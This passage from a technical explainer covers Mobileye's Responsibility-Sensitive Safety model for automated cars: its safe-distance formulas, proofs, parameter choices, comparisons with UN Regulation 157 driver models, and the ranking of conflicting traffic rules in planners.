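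Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject simulation as proof of safety, because checking the simulator is as hard as checking the planner. A simulator may predict one planner's crash rate perfectly and still be wrong about the next, if the new planner confuses human drivers with odd behavior and the simulated drivers don't react to it.

### Five rules and one distance

RSS formalises five common-sense rules:

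1. A driver must not run into the car in front.
2. Changing lanes must not amount to a reckless cut-in.
3. Drivers may use the right of way when others yield it, but may not seize it.
4. Where the view is poor, drivers must take extra care.
5. A driver who is able to prevent a crash must do so, unless that would cause a different one.

The first rule yields the best-known formula. Suppose one car follows another along a single lane and neither ever reverses. The following car needs a gap large enough that it can stop in time even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as can reasonably be expected. The formula uses the speeds of the rear car (v_r) and the front car (v_f), and four fixed parameters:

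- ρ is the response time, the longest the rear car may take before it starts to brake.
- a is the greatest acceleration the rear car might apply during the response time.
- b_min is the gentlest braking the rear car may use after the response time.
- b_max is the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car.

```
d_min = v_r·ρ  +  ½·a·ρ²  +  (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min)  −  v_f² / (2·b_max)
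```

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Each term is a length of road:

- **v_r·ρ** is the distance the rear car covers at its present speed before it reacts.
- **½·a·ρ²** is the extra distance it covers if it happens to be accelerating during that time. This is the worst case, since the driver or planner may have been speeding up when the car in front began to brake.
- **(v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min)** is its braking distance. The speed in the brackets is higher than v_r because of the acceleration.
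- **v_f² / (2·b_max)** is the distance the front car covers before it stops. The formula subtracts this because the front car's stopping point is further up the road.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains why comparing the two stopping points is enough. The front car brakes harder, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster until it stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops, so if the cars are apart at both moments, they are apart throughout.

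Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 15 metres at its initial speed and another 0.4 metres from accelerating, reaching 31.5 m/s. It then needs 124 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.25 metres. The required gap is 15 + 0.4 + 124 − 56.25, or about 83 metres.

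If the rear car commits to braking at 6 m/s², its braking distance falls to 82.7 metres and the required gap halves to about 42 metres. The table shows how other changes affect the same example.

| Rear car | Front car | Response time | Own braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 83 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 42 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 72 m |
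| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 1 s | 4 m/s² | 111 m |
| 30 m/s | standing still | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 139 m |
| 15 m/s | 15 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 28 m |

The two studies of recorded traffic assumed response times of 0.3 and 1 second, and the difference changes the required gap here by 39 metres.

The front car's braking limit has the largest effect on how the rear car drives. If the rear car must allow for braking of any force, the last term disappears and it has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. On a motorway it would then need a gap of 139 metres, which normal traffic does not allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to fix the parameters. The next section covers the dispute over which values to choose.

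When two cars head towards each other in one lane, their braking distances add up instead of cancelling. At 15 m/s each, with the parameters of the first example, they need about 84 metres between them. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder than the other.

### The proper response

When the gap falls below the required distance, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and requires a proper response. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops and the gap is still too small, it must not start moving. The front car's only duty is not to brake harder than b_max.

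The required braking is usually mild. In the 83-metre example, slowing by 1 m/s shortens the required gap by about 8 metres, so a car that has drifted a metre too close needs to brake only lightly. A good planner should rarely need to do even that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intend the limits for extreme cases and expect the planner to drive comfortably inside them.

RSS limits only the acceleration and steering that a planner outputs, so engineers can apply it whether the planner uses hand-written rules or a neural network. Mobileye says that RSS forms the basis of its own vehicles' driving policy. A later section covers enforcing such limits with a separate safety filter.

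### Sideways distance and cutting in

Cars on a multi-lane road can also collide sideways. RSS measures positions along and across the lane, so a car following a bend does not count as moving sideways. RSS derives the safe lateral distance in the same way as the safe following distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other at a set sideways rate during the response time, then brake sideways until they stop drifting. The distance must be large enough to leave a small margin, μ, between them.

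Suppose sideways acceleration and braking are both 1 m/s² and the response time is 0.5 seconds. Two cars driving straight ahead could each drift 25 centimetres, so they need half a metre between them, plus the margin. If one is already moving sideways towards the other at 1 m/s, it could travel 1.75 metres before it stops drifting, and the required distance rises to 2 metres plus the margin.

A collision requires the cars to be too close both lengthways and sideways, so RSS calls a situation dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars driving side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one moves over until the sideways distance is also unsafe, it has to stop moving over and the other must not drift towards it. When one car follows another in the same lane, the sideways distance is already unsafe, so the rear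 car has to brake if the lengthways distance becomes unsafe too.

This makes the second rule precise. A driver who moves into a lane far enough ahead of the car behind has cut in safely, and the car behind must then keep its distance. If the gap is too short, the cut-in is reckless and the driver must abandon the manoeuvre.

The fifth rule adds a duty for the victim of a reckless cut-in. If another car does not respond properly, the planner must take an evasive manoeuvre if it can find one. The planner predicts the other car's path by assuming that the car will keep its present acceleration until it stops. The manoeuvre must avoid the crash, end in a safe situation and keep within the proper response owed to everyone else. It can break traffic law, as in Mobileye's example of a car that swerves into the next lane to avoid an object that has suddenly appeared.

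### Junctions, pedestrians and hidden road users

Roads that meet at a junction do not share a "lengthways" direction. Relative to a car on the main road, a car approaching a stop sign on a side road is moving sideways at high speed, so the rules so far would make the main-road car slow down for it. RSS avoids this by assigning priorities to routes. The situation is safe, and the main-road car can drive normally, as long as the side-road car can still accelerate for the response time, brake at b_min and stop short of the main road.

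RSS also allows the side-road car to pull out in front of the main-road car if the main-road car has room to stop behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider this crucial in dense traffic. The German intersection formula encodes the same duty, but it is violated when a car close behind has to brake more than gently. It therefore rules out some manoeuvres that RSS allows, because RSS requires only that the other car can stop in time.

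Traffic lights change who has priority but do not remove the duty to be careful. Right of way is "given, not taken", so a driver with a green light must still brake for a car that got stuck in the junction after its light turned red, if there is enough room to do so.

Under RSS, pedestrians have priority on a residential street, and a standing pedestrian is assumed to be able to set off in any direction. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², the pedestrian could move 50 centimetres before stopping again, so the car must be able to stop at least that far away. For someone running at 10 km/h, the same calculation gives about 5 metres, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give 15. When a pedestrian is waiting at a red light beside a crossing, the car has priority and may drive past at normal speed. If the pedestrian then steps out too late for the car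 to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS.

The fourth rule covers road users the car cannot see. If the planner had to assume that any hidden place might contain someone moving at any speed, the car could never leave a side street with a building on the corner, because a fast enough car might always be approaching behind the building. RSS therefore lets the planner ignore hidden road users moving faster than a limit that depends on the location, as well as situations that could arise only if someone else had already failed to respond properly.

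The second exemption matters on motorways, where the car ahead may swerve at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. At 30 m/s, even a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and many drivers follow more closely than that. Under RSS, the following car can rely on the car ahead to keep a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, so the following car is not to blame if it hits the stationary vehicle. The car that swerved behaved improperly but was not in the crash, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that there may be no clearly responsible party.

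The exemption for speed is harder to accept when the hidden person is a child behind a parked car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the car can assume a hidden pedestrian won't run into the road. Many drivers slow down on a street with children and parked cars because a child might run out, and a court might expect the same of an autonomous vehicle. The assumption also would not protect a vehicle's owner under the Dutch rule that makes owners pay in most collisions with pedestrians.

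### Why nobody collides if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the proper response, no collisions occur, a state they call "utopia". The proof considers two cars at a time and works by induction, showing that a safe moment always leads to another safe moment with no crash in between:

1. *A crash can happen only in a dangerous situation.* Cars that touch are closer than the safe distance in both directions.
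2. *The drive begins safely.* A car may not set off while the situation is dangerous.
3. *Danger begins at the edge of safety.* Distances change continuously, so when a situation becomes dangerous, the cars have just been a safe distance apart, and that distance was calculated to leave room for the response.
4. *Everyone then responds properly.* The rear car brakes in time, and the front car does not brake harder than b_max.
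5. *The danger therefore ends without a crash.* Either the distance becomes safe again or the cars stop closing on each other. The next safe moment brings the argument back to step 3.

This covers one pair of cars, but a car in traffic belongs to many pairs. Each pair's proper response limits the car's acceleration, and the car can meet all the limits by obeying the strictest. This works only because RSS never requires a car to speed up. If a car had to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind, it might have to speed up for the car behind and brake for the car ahead at the same time. The pairwise method also takes little computation, since the amount grows in proportion to the number of cars nearby.

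Hidden road users require one more step in the argument. A third car can hide two cars from each other while seeing both. If the third car responds properly to each of them, the situation between the two hidden cars cannot be one that only improper behaviour could produce, so they must also respond properly to each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this by induction from short distances to long ones.

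Step 4 matters most, since no planner can make other drivers comply. If only one car follows RSS, the proof still shows that it will not run into the car ahead, provided that car does not reverse or brake harder than b_max. The proof does not rule out a collision from behind. It also assumes that the car has detected the vehicle in front, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out, and that it has an accurate estimate of how well it can brake on the current road surface.

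Hasuo describes RSS as a contract in which each driver has duties and may rely on others to keep theirs. He also points out that existing proofs leave many of the huge number of driving scenarios uncovered. Each RSS rule pairs a condition with a proper response for one kind of scenario, and a whole drive is provably safe only if each moment of it is covered by at least one rule. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) derives and proves such conditions for intersections.

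The original RSS rules do not ensure that a car reaches its destination. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) gives the example of a car that must cross lanes to pull over. The rules would keep it from hitting anyone but might never let it reach the hard shoulder. An extension called goal-aware RSS works backwards from the goal through each lane change to calculate the conditions under which the car can complete them all safely.

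### Checking the proof by machine

Mobileye's researchers wrote their proofs by hand. When Roohi and colleagues restated the rules for a straight road in strict mathematical form, they found several problems. In the version they examined, a rear car that had stopped during a dangerous situation could never move forward again. In the current version of Mobileye's paper, the duty to brake ends once the distance is safe.

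They also noticed that RSS allows time for a car to react but assumes it knows other cars' positions and speeds instantly. They argue informally that cars following the rules could crash if their observations are delayed. Counting the sensing delay as part of the response time seems to address this objection, but it requires a longer gap. Roohi and colleagues looked at nine automatic verification tools and found none that could express the problem.

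Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, instead used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that a person guides through the proof. It is designed for systems that combine a computer's discrete decisions with continuous motion. In their model, both cars may accelerate or brake within their limits as long as the gap is safe, and must respond properly when it is not. The cars then move for up to one response time and choose again, any number of times.

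The proof depends on a condition that stays true after every round: if the rear car brakes at b_min and the front car at b_max, the rear car stops behind the front one. Strauss and Mitsch proved this for cars travelling in the same direction and adapted it to cars meeting head-on. They also proved that if the cars start any closer than the required distance, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash. In the example above, the worst case requires a gap of 83 metres, though the proof does not show how often that case occurs.

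They turned the model into Python code and generated a monitor that compares a simulated car's behaviour with the behaviour allowed by the proof. When they gave the rear car a faulty controller, the monitor raised an alarm at the moment the car should have begun its proper response, early enough for braking to have prevented the crash.

The result covers less than the RSS paper. It leaves out sideways movement, because a car can change its sideways direction without stopping first, which breaks the proof's structure. It also leaves out tyre friction, pedestrians and junctions. The printed formula mistakenly omits the squared response time from the acceleration term. Without that factor the theorem would be false for response times longer than a second, so Mobileye's paper is the safer source for anyone implementing the distance.

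### Blame as the target

Roohi and colleagues say RSS aims to prevent only those accidents for which the car would be blamed. Mobileye's statements support both this view and a broader one. Highways Magazine quotes its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, as saying that "the ability to assign fault is the key". Mobileye also says that human judgement means "avoiding accidents and not merely avoiding blame". The fifth rule supports the broader view, since it makes a car try to avoid a crash that would be somebody else's fault.

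The guarantee about blame is partly a matter of definition. Under RSS, a driver is responsible for a crash if that driver did not respond properly, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible. Roohi and colleagues state this as a theorem and note that it is obvious. A rule that blamed nobody would give the same guarantee and prevent no crashes. RSS gets its substance from the further claim that at least one party is responsible for every crash, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue holds when no road user is hidden from view. The definition must also match what people mean by fault, which no proof can establish.

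Hasuo still sees practical value in RSS because manufacturers do not know where their liability ends, and a record of compliance with exact rules would be strong evidence that a car had acted responsibly. That seems right, but a court can weigh the record against other evidence. For example, a car could have a perfect RSS record and still have killed a child after assuming that no child would run into the road.

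RSS can also permit driving that traffic law forbids. Under RSS, the front car may brake at up to b_max at any time for no reason, whereas German law prohibits abrupt braking without cause. A planner therefore needs the translated traffic rules as well.

### Duties and permissions

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, examined the RSS rules as duties and permissions, using a form of deontic logic in which a car ought to bring something about if all of its best available actions guarantee it. They translated the short common-sense versions of the rules instead of Mobileye's formulas, and left out the fourth and fifth rules as too vague. Mobileye's paper defines both, so the criticism of vagueness applies only to the short versions.

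Even the rule "do not hit someone from behind" can be read in two ways. It may require the car to ensure that no collision happens, in which case the duty disappears once a collision is unavoidable. It may instead forbid the car from deliberately causing a collision, and then the duty remains but the car trivially meets it.

The right-of-way rule caused more trouble. Their first version forbade a car to proceed unless everyone had given way to it. For a car that is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, the logic turned this into a duty to make everyone else give way. They replaced it with a duty not to proceed without right of way. That rule alone could leave traffic stuck forever, much as Google's car got stuck at its four-way stop, so they added a duty on the whole group of drivers to give way to someone.

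Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that a car changing lanes should not have to wait for a gap so large that nobody else needs to adjust. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read this as permission to drive assertively. A car with this permission may still wait, and it must still meet its other duties. This reading separates assertive from aggressive driving more clearly than a single distance can.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object mainly to the pairwise method, in which RSS holds a car responsible only for crashes between itself and another car. A car that brakes repeatedly could make the car behind it brake too, causing a third car to run into that one. A car that darts across two lanes could startle a driver into hitting someone else. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as permitting a car not to refrain from such behaviour, and in their logic, not refraining from something is the same as doing it. RSS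 would then permit cars to help cause other people's accidents.

How much this gap matters depends on how people use RSS. If a regulator adopted RSS as the whole definition of careful driving, the gap would be serious, because a driver who startles others into a crash can be negligent. If RSS is one limit on a planner that must also satisfy other rules, the omission does not permit the planner to endanger third parties, and engineers can penalise erratic braking elsewhere. Adding the duty to RSS itself would require a car to consider all the vehicles around it together, and its duties to different drivers could conflict, which the pairwise method prevents.

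## Choosing the formula's parameters and testing them in traffic

The gap that the RSS distance formula requires at given speeds depends on the values chosen for the response time, the acceleration limit and the two braking limits. Two teams can therefore both implement the formula correctly and build cars that follow traffic at very different distances. The table shows the required gap for four sets of values when both cars travel at 100 km/h.

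| Values | Response time | Rear car's acceleration | Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasuo's example | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 61 m |
| Matched to a German rule of thumb | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 48 m |
| UN driver model, gentle braking | 0.75 s | none | 4 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 62 m |
| UN driver model, hard braking | 0.75 s | none | 6 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 30 m |

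The second set comes from *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024). German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres of half their speed in km/h, so 50 metres at 100 km/h, and the paper sets the rear car's braking to match. The response time is twice as long as in Hasuo's example, but the gap is shorter because the rear car must brake harder. The last two rows use values from the human driver model in UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves on motorways. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists these values. The regulation uses them in a different formula, so the gaps here only illustrate what they would mean in RSS.

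Hasuo says that traffic law, regional custom and the vehicle's specifications should determine the parameter values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness, which developers can tune to local expectations. In practice, the manufacturer chooses the values unless someone else does. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for its open-source RSS library, describes the constants as still open to discussion and regulation, so the library lets users set them. A manufacturer that chooses its own values also sets the standard by which its car is judged careful, which is a good reason for Mobileye's researchers to want regulators to choose them.

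### IEEE 2846

The engineering standards body IEEE published a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. According to IEEE's working group page, it defines a minimum set of assumptions about what other road users might reasonably do in each of a set of traffic scenarios. Anyone developing a safety model for an automated car has to consider them. When one car follows another, for instance, the developer has to allow for the front car braking. The standard is technology-neutral, so it does not require RSS.

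IEEE 2846 specifies which assumptions to make but leaves their values to the developer, so two developers could both follow the standard and assume different braking limits for the car ahead. In April 2025, IEEE published a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, that describes ways to find and check the values (IEEE, 2025). The 2022 edition of IEEE 2846 remains in force. IEEE has approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, which it says adds lane-change scenarios and more types of road user, and the working group's page lists it as awaiting publication.

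The standard excludes errors in perception and prediction, and it does not claim to guarantee the safety of the whole system.

### Fitting the parameters to human drivers

Another way to choose the values is to estimate which ones human drivers seem to use. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (Huang, Elli and colleagues, 2021), by researchers at Arizona State University and Intel, then Mobileye's parent company, does this with recordings from Los Angeles freeways. Elli gives the details in *AV Safety Metrics* (2021). The data cover three hours at two locations and more than 30,000 vehicles. The team labelled moments when one vehicle was following another as critical if a driver braked at 4 m/s² or harder, which happened in 0.15% of cases.

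A search algorithm then looked for the four parameter values that brought the RSS distance as close as possible to the gaps drivers kept in the safe cases. As a check, the fitted distance had to be at least as long as the gaps in the few critical cases. The fitted response time was 1.92 seconds, which Elli replaced with an assumed 0.5 seconds to apply the result to an automated car. At 30 m/s, this change alone shortens the required gap by more than 43 metres.

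The method needs data from very few crashes or near-crashes, which are rare in any recording. But it treats the gaps people keep as the gaps they ought to keep, which Fraade-Blanar and colleagues warn against. A fit of this kind also tends to run through the middle of the data, so many ordinary drivers will keep less than the fitted distance.

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, changed the formula instead. They considered the original RSS overly conservative because it assumes that the following car might accelerate at full strength during its response time. Their version uses the car's acceleration at the previous time step and adds a small gap for when both cars are stopped. They had two standard speed controllers drive the following car under RSS limits in 6,146 car-following cases from Shanghai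 freeways, 223 of which were near-crashes.

With the new version, the cars drove faster on average, accelerated more comfortably and left smaller gaps. RSS reduced the severity of at least 80% of the human drivers' near-crashes. In most of them, one controller with the modified formula raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. Time to collision is the time until two vehicles would hit each other if both kept their course and speed. But the change gives up part of the proof, because a car could accelerate harder during its response time than it did a moment earlier. In the 83-metre example above, assuming no acceleration would cut the gap to 71 metres.

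### Ordinary gaps, traffic flow and cut-ins

The share of drivers who keep less than the RSS distance depends heavily on the parameter values, which partly explains why the earlier studies of recorded traffic found figures as different as 37% and 8%. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored drivers in a public Waymo dataset against a safety-distance rule, using 14.3 million data points. Just over half followed it strictly, and most of the others fell only slightly short. Some of the worst scores were errors in the data, such as two detected vehicles overlapping.

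If every car kept the RSS distance, the parameters would also determine how much traffic a road could carry. Suppose all cars are 5 metres long and travel at 30 m/s. With the 83-metre gap, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour. With the 42-metre gap, which assumes harder braking, it carries about 2,300, roughly what a busy motorway lane carries today.

A single cautious car has a different problem, because other drivers see a gap of 83 metres as room to move into. Suppose a driver merges 40 metres ahead of the car at the same speed. This is dangerous under RSS, so the car has to brake at 4 m/s² until it slows by about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. The next driver can then cut in more easily because the car is slower than the surrounding traffic. Under the 42-metre setting, the same merge would require hardly any braking. By the formula Esterle and colleagues used, about a quarter of lane changes leave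 too little room behind the merging car, so a car with cautious settings would have to respond often.

Under RSS, a car responds to a slowing car ahead only by braking. *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving* (2020) also allows a swerve. At high speed, a car needs less distance to steer around an obstacle than to stop behind it, so cars could follow each other more closely. At low speed, they would keep the RSS distance. The gap must allow for the car ahead swerving and revealing a third car that is braking, and the paper proves by induction that a line of cars keeping this distance is safe.

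### RSS and the driver models in UN Regulation 157

Under Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle forum approved in 2021, a car driving itself must not cause a collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation describes models of a competent and careful human driver for judging which collisions are preventable. If a model avoids a crash in simulation, the automated car should too.

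The regulation now contains two such models. The careful-driver model detects a cut-in once the other vehicle is more than 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. It brakes hard after a fixed delay, but only if the time to collision is below two seconds. The fuzzy safety model predicts whether the paths of the two vehicles will cross and brakes in proportion to the risk, gently at first and at up to 6 m/s² if a crash is imminent.

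In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch institute TNO, compared RSS with both models and a fourth. The fourth model is based on another paragraph of the regulation and brakes at 6 m/s² when the time to collision falls below a threshold. They took real situations from drone recordings of German motorways and replaced the following car with each model. The recordings contained no crashes, so they started each situation at ten different gaps, from 2 seconds to 0.2 seconds of driving time.

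| Model | Crashes in 3,620 cut-ins | Crashes in 8,190 cut-outs | Crashes in 4,820 cases of a braking car ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS | 266 | 21 | 6 |
| Fuzzy safety model | 387 | 23 | 15 |
| Threshold model | 349 | 195 | 2,202 |
| Careful-driver model | 538 | 65 | 1,303 |

In a cut-out, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one. RSS had the fewest crashes in all three situations, though the fuzzy model came close in all but cut-ins. The two models that brake only when the time to collision is low did very badly behind a braking car, because they don't account for its deceleration and start braking too late.

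The table overstates the advantage of RSS in everyday traffic. At motorway speeds, more than half of the starting gaps are already shorter than RSS requires with typical parameter values, so an RSS car begins to slow down immediately, sometimes before anything has happened. A human who did this every time would be hard to drive behind. Some of the cut-in crashes were side impacts, in which the other vehicle drove into the car. De Gelder and Op den Camp, who were studying how best to describe test scenarios, say that establishing a true baseline for automated cars needs further research.

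*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022), by the fuzzy model's developers, reaches a different conclusion. It compares RSS, the fuzzy model and the regulation's models at the time on real traffic data, and finds that the fuzzy model best separates preventable from unpreventable situations. It criticizes RSS for either doing nothing or braking, whereas a defensive driver eases off early and avoids the emergency. This is a fair criticism of RSS as a model of a human driver, but it matters less for a planner, which can drive smoothly inside the RSS limits.

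Neither UN model has proved to represent a careful human driver reliably. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested them on 38 real near-crashes, all cut-ins, from a large American study of volunteers' driving. They removed each driver's emergency braking from the recording, kept the car at a constant speed and let the model take over. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

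The careful-driver model braked in 34 cases. In 27 of them it braked later than the human, and it crashed in three. The human drivers had avoided all of these crashes, although two thirds of the drivers were under 35 and probably no more careful than average. The fuzzy model had no crashes, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 cases, five times by more than two seconds. Once it braked for a car two lanes away. A benchmark that brakes too late lets dangerous cars pass the test, and one that brakes too early may count a crash as preventable when no human could have prevented it. A good result against either model is therefore weak evidence that RSS, or any other system, drives as well as a careful person.

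### Road surface, slopes and brakes

The RSS proof assumes that the car knows how hard both vehicles can brake. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how often this assumption fails. Braking depends on the friction between tyres and road, which changes with rain, ice, temperature and tread. On a downhill slope, gravity works against the brakes. In a curve, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for stopping. The front car may have better brakes than the planner expects, and the rear car's brakes may be hot or wet. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for example if the front car brakes on a cleared strip of a snowy road while the rear car's tyres are on ice.

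Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can miss collisions because it compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough as long as the front car brakes harder. But if both cars travel at 30 m/s, and the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front one at only 3 m/s², the front car stops so much further on that the formula requires no gap. The rear car may still be accelerating when the front car begins to brake, and with the earlier response time of 0.5 seconds it closes in by about 1.7 metres before it has slowed to the same speed. If the gap was a metre, the cars collide. Koopman and colleagues add a second condition to cover such cases.

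A planner that handled uncertainty about friction by assuming the worst would keep gaps that nobody would accept on a dry summer day. With both cars at 25 m/s, the rear one on ice and the front one on a good surface, Koopman and colleagues calculate a required gap of more than half a kilometre.

They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small sets, called micro operational design domains, such as a dry, flat motorway or a steep road with patches of ice. Engineers calculate the RSS distance for the worst case within each set, and the car switches between sets as it estimates the conditions. It can also use prior expectations to choose, so it might switch to the ice settings before a bridge in near-freezing weather even if it has detected no ice. When a ball rolls into the street, the car might slow down sharply because a child may follow. This handles the problem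 of the child behind a parked car better than the original paper does, because the assumption can change with the surroundings.

The proof then holds only if the car has chosen the right set of parameters. Koopman and colleagues expect the objection that this only moves the uncertainty around, and reply that uncertainty is easier to manage in one place. This seems right, although choosing the set becomes as critical to safety as the brakes. Weast, a co-author, worked at Intel, which also funded the study, so the study's criticisms come from people with an interest in making RSS work.

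### Errors in sensing

The formula takes measured distances and speeds as exact. At 30 m/s, if the front car is travelling 1 m/s slower than the sensors report, the required gap in the 83-metre example grows by 3.7 metres. The simplest remedy is to treat each measurement as a range and use the worst value in that range. Hasuo cites work by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) on making RSS tolerate errors of this kind. A vehicle that a neural network misses completely is harder to deal with, because there is no measurement to put a range around. As partial remedies, Hasuo mentions using the network's confidence scores and looking for contradictions between different types of sensor.

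In Mobileye's original paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues combine several sensing systems and argue that only about 100,000 hours of recorded driving can be enough to show that the combination meets their target of one fatality per billion hours. If two systems each make a dangerous mistake once in about 30,000 hours and their mistakes are independent, both will make one in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Heavy rain or low sun can disturb several sensors at once, so the independence assumption needs its own evidence.

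### Drivers who exceed the assumed limits

If the car in front brakes from 30 m/s at 10 m/s², when the planner has assumed at most 8, it stops in 11 metres less than assumed and the guarantee no longer holds. The defence is that the car behind is not to blame, because nobody can plan for everything. Hasuo gives the example of a comet hitting the car ahead, where the car behind would not be responsible for the resulting collision.

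The rear car also has a practical defence, because its braking limit in RSS is only the minimum braking it must apply. If that minimum is 4 m/s² and the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead, it stops in 25 metres less, which is more than the distance it lost. A developer who sets a higher minimum to shorten the gap uses up this reserve, so two cars that both satisfy RSS can cope very differently with a driver who breaks the assumptions.

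Other researchers want to drop worst-case assumptions where they do not fit. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses recorded driving to learn what share of the effort to avoid a collision each driver usually makes in a given scene. The car then limits its steering and acceleration according to its share. This allows less cautious driving, but the car relies on other people behaving as they usually do. The learned share also describes custom, which may differ from what a court would expect.

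### Reaching a destination

Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* how goal-aware RSS handles a car that must cross lanes to pull over. They borrow a method for proving programs correct, in which each step has a condition that must hold before it and another that will hold after it. The steps might be to accelerate past a neighbouring car, move over, and brake on the hard shoulder. If the condition after each step guarantees the condition before the next, the proofs of the steps combine into a proof of the whole manoeuvre.

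However, somebody has to derive the rules for each scenario. JST, the Japanese agency that funded much of the research, estimates that a complex scenario takes a few weeks' work with supporting software. The number of scenarios is huge, but Hasuo argues that a proved rule stays proved, so the collection can only grow. Until the collection covers most of what happens on a road, a car that uses it will still meet many situations in which the car has no guarantee of reaching its goal.

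### RSS in vehicles and software

Almost all the evidence that RSS runs in real vehicles comes from Mobileye and Intel. Mobileye describes RSS as the basis of its own driving policy and a crucial element in the effort to deploy autonomous vehicles around the world. In 2019 Koopman and colleagues reported that RSS was running in the companies' test fleet of fully automated vehicles, but their paper is linked to Intel, so it isn't independent confirmation.

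The software is easier to verify because anyone can read Intel's library. Hasuo notes that developers can use it with simulation environments such as Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's driving platform. The library's availability is not evidence that any other firm relies on RSS on public roads. Even a firm that does could use any parameter values, and in the table at the start of this section, the same formula requires a distance of 30 or 62 metres, depending on those values.

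Outside Mobileye, the clearest use of RSS is as a measuring tool, which works whatever software drives the car. In 2020 the Institute of Automated Mobility in Arizona proposed a list of safety metrics for automated cars, several of which use the RSS distances. One counts the times the automated car creates a situation in which it is too close to another car both lengthways and sideways. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* uses the RSS distance to find dangerous moments in recorded traffic.

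## Ranking rules that conflict, and Waymo's school-bus recall

A planner that encodes traffic laws and RSS limits will still sometimes be unable to satisfy every requirement at once. When a delivery truck blocks the lane, for example, the car must either hold up traffic or cross a solid line. To let the planner compare violations, engineers can give each one a numerical penalty or rank the rules by importance.

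### Why a single penalty fails

Suppose a planner adds one point to a trajectory's score for every second of delay and a fixed penalty, P, for every broken rule, then drives the trajectory with the lowest score. At a red light with 60 seconds left, waiting adds 60 points and driving through adds P, so the car waits only if P is above 60. Behind a truck that will block the lane for 45 seconds, waiting adds 45 points and crossing the solid line to pass adds P. Most drivers would pass if nothing were coming, but the car does so only if P is below 45. No value of P meets both conditions, and with a penalty of 50 the car makes both mistakes, running the red light and waiting behind the truck.

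Separate penalties solve both cases. With 100 points for running a red light and 20 for crossing a solid line, the car waits at the light and passes the truck. But if the light will stay red for another 120 seconds, waiting adds 120 points, and the car drives through. If the planner also counts the delay to three cars waiting behind, each second adds four points, and the car runs the light whenever the wait exceeds 25 seconds.

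In a strict ranking, the planner considers a lower rule only when trajectories are equal on every higher one. Engineers put "do not run a red light" above "avoid delay", so the car waits whether the light lasts one minute or ten. For the truck, they put "avoid delay" above "do not cross a solid line". Mathematicians call such a ranking a lexicographic order because a dictionary sorts words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

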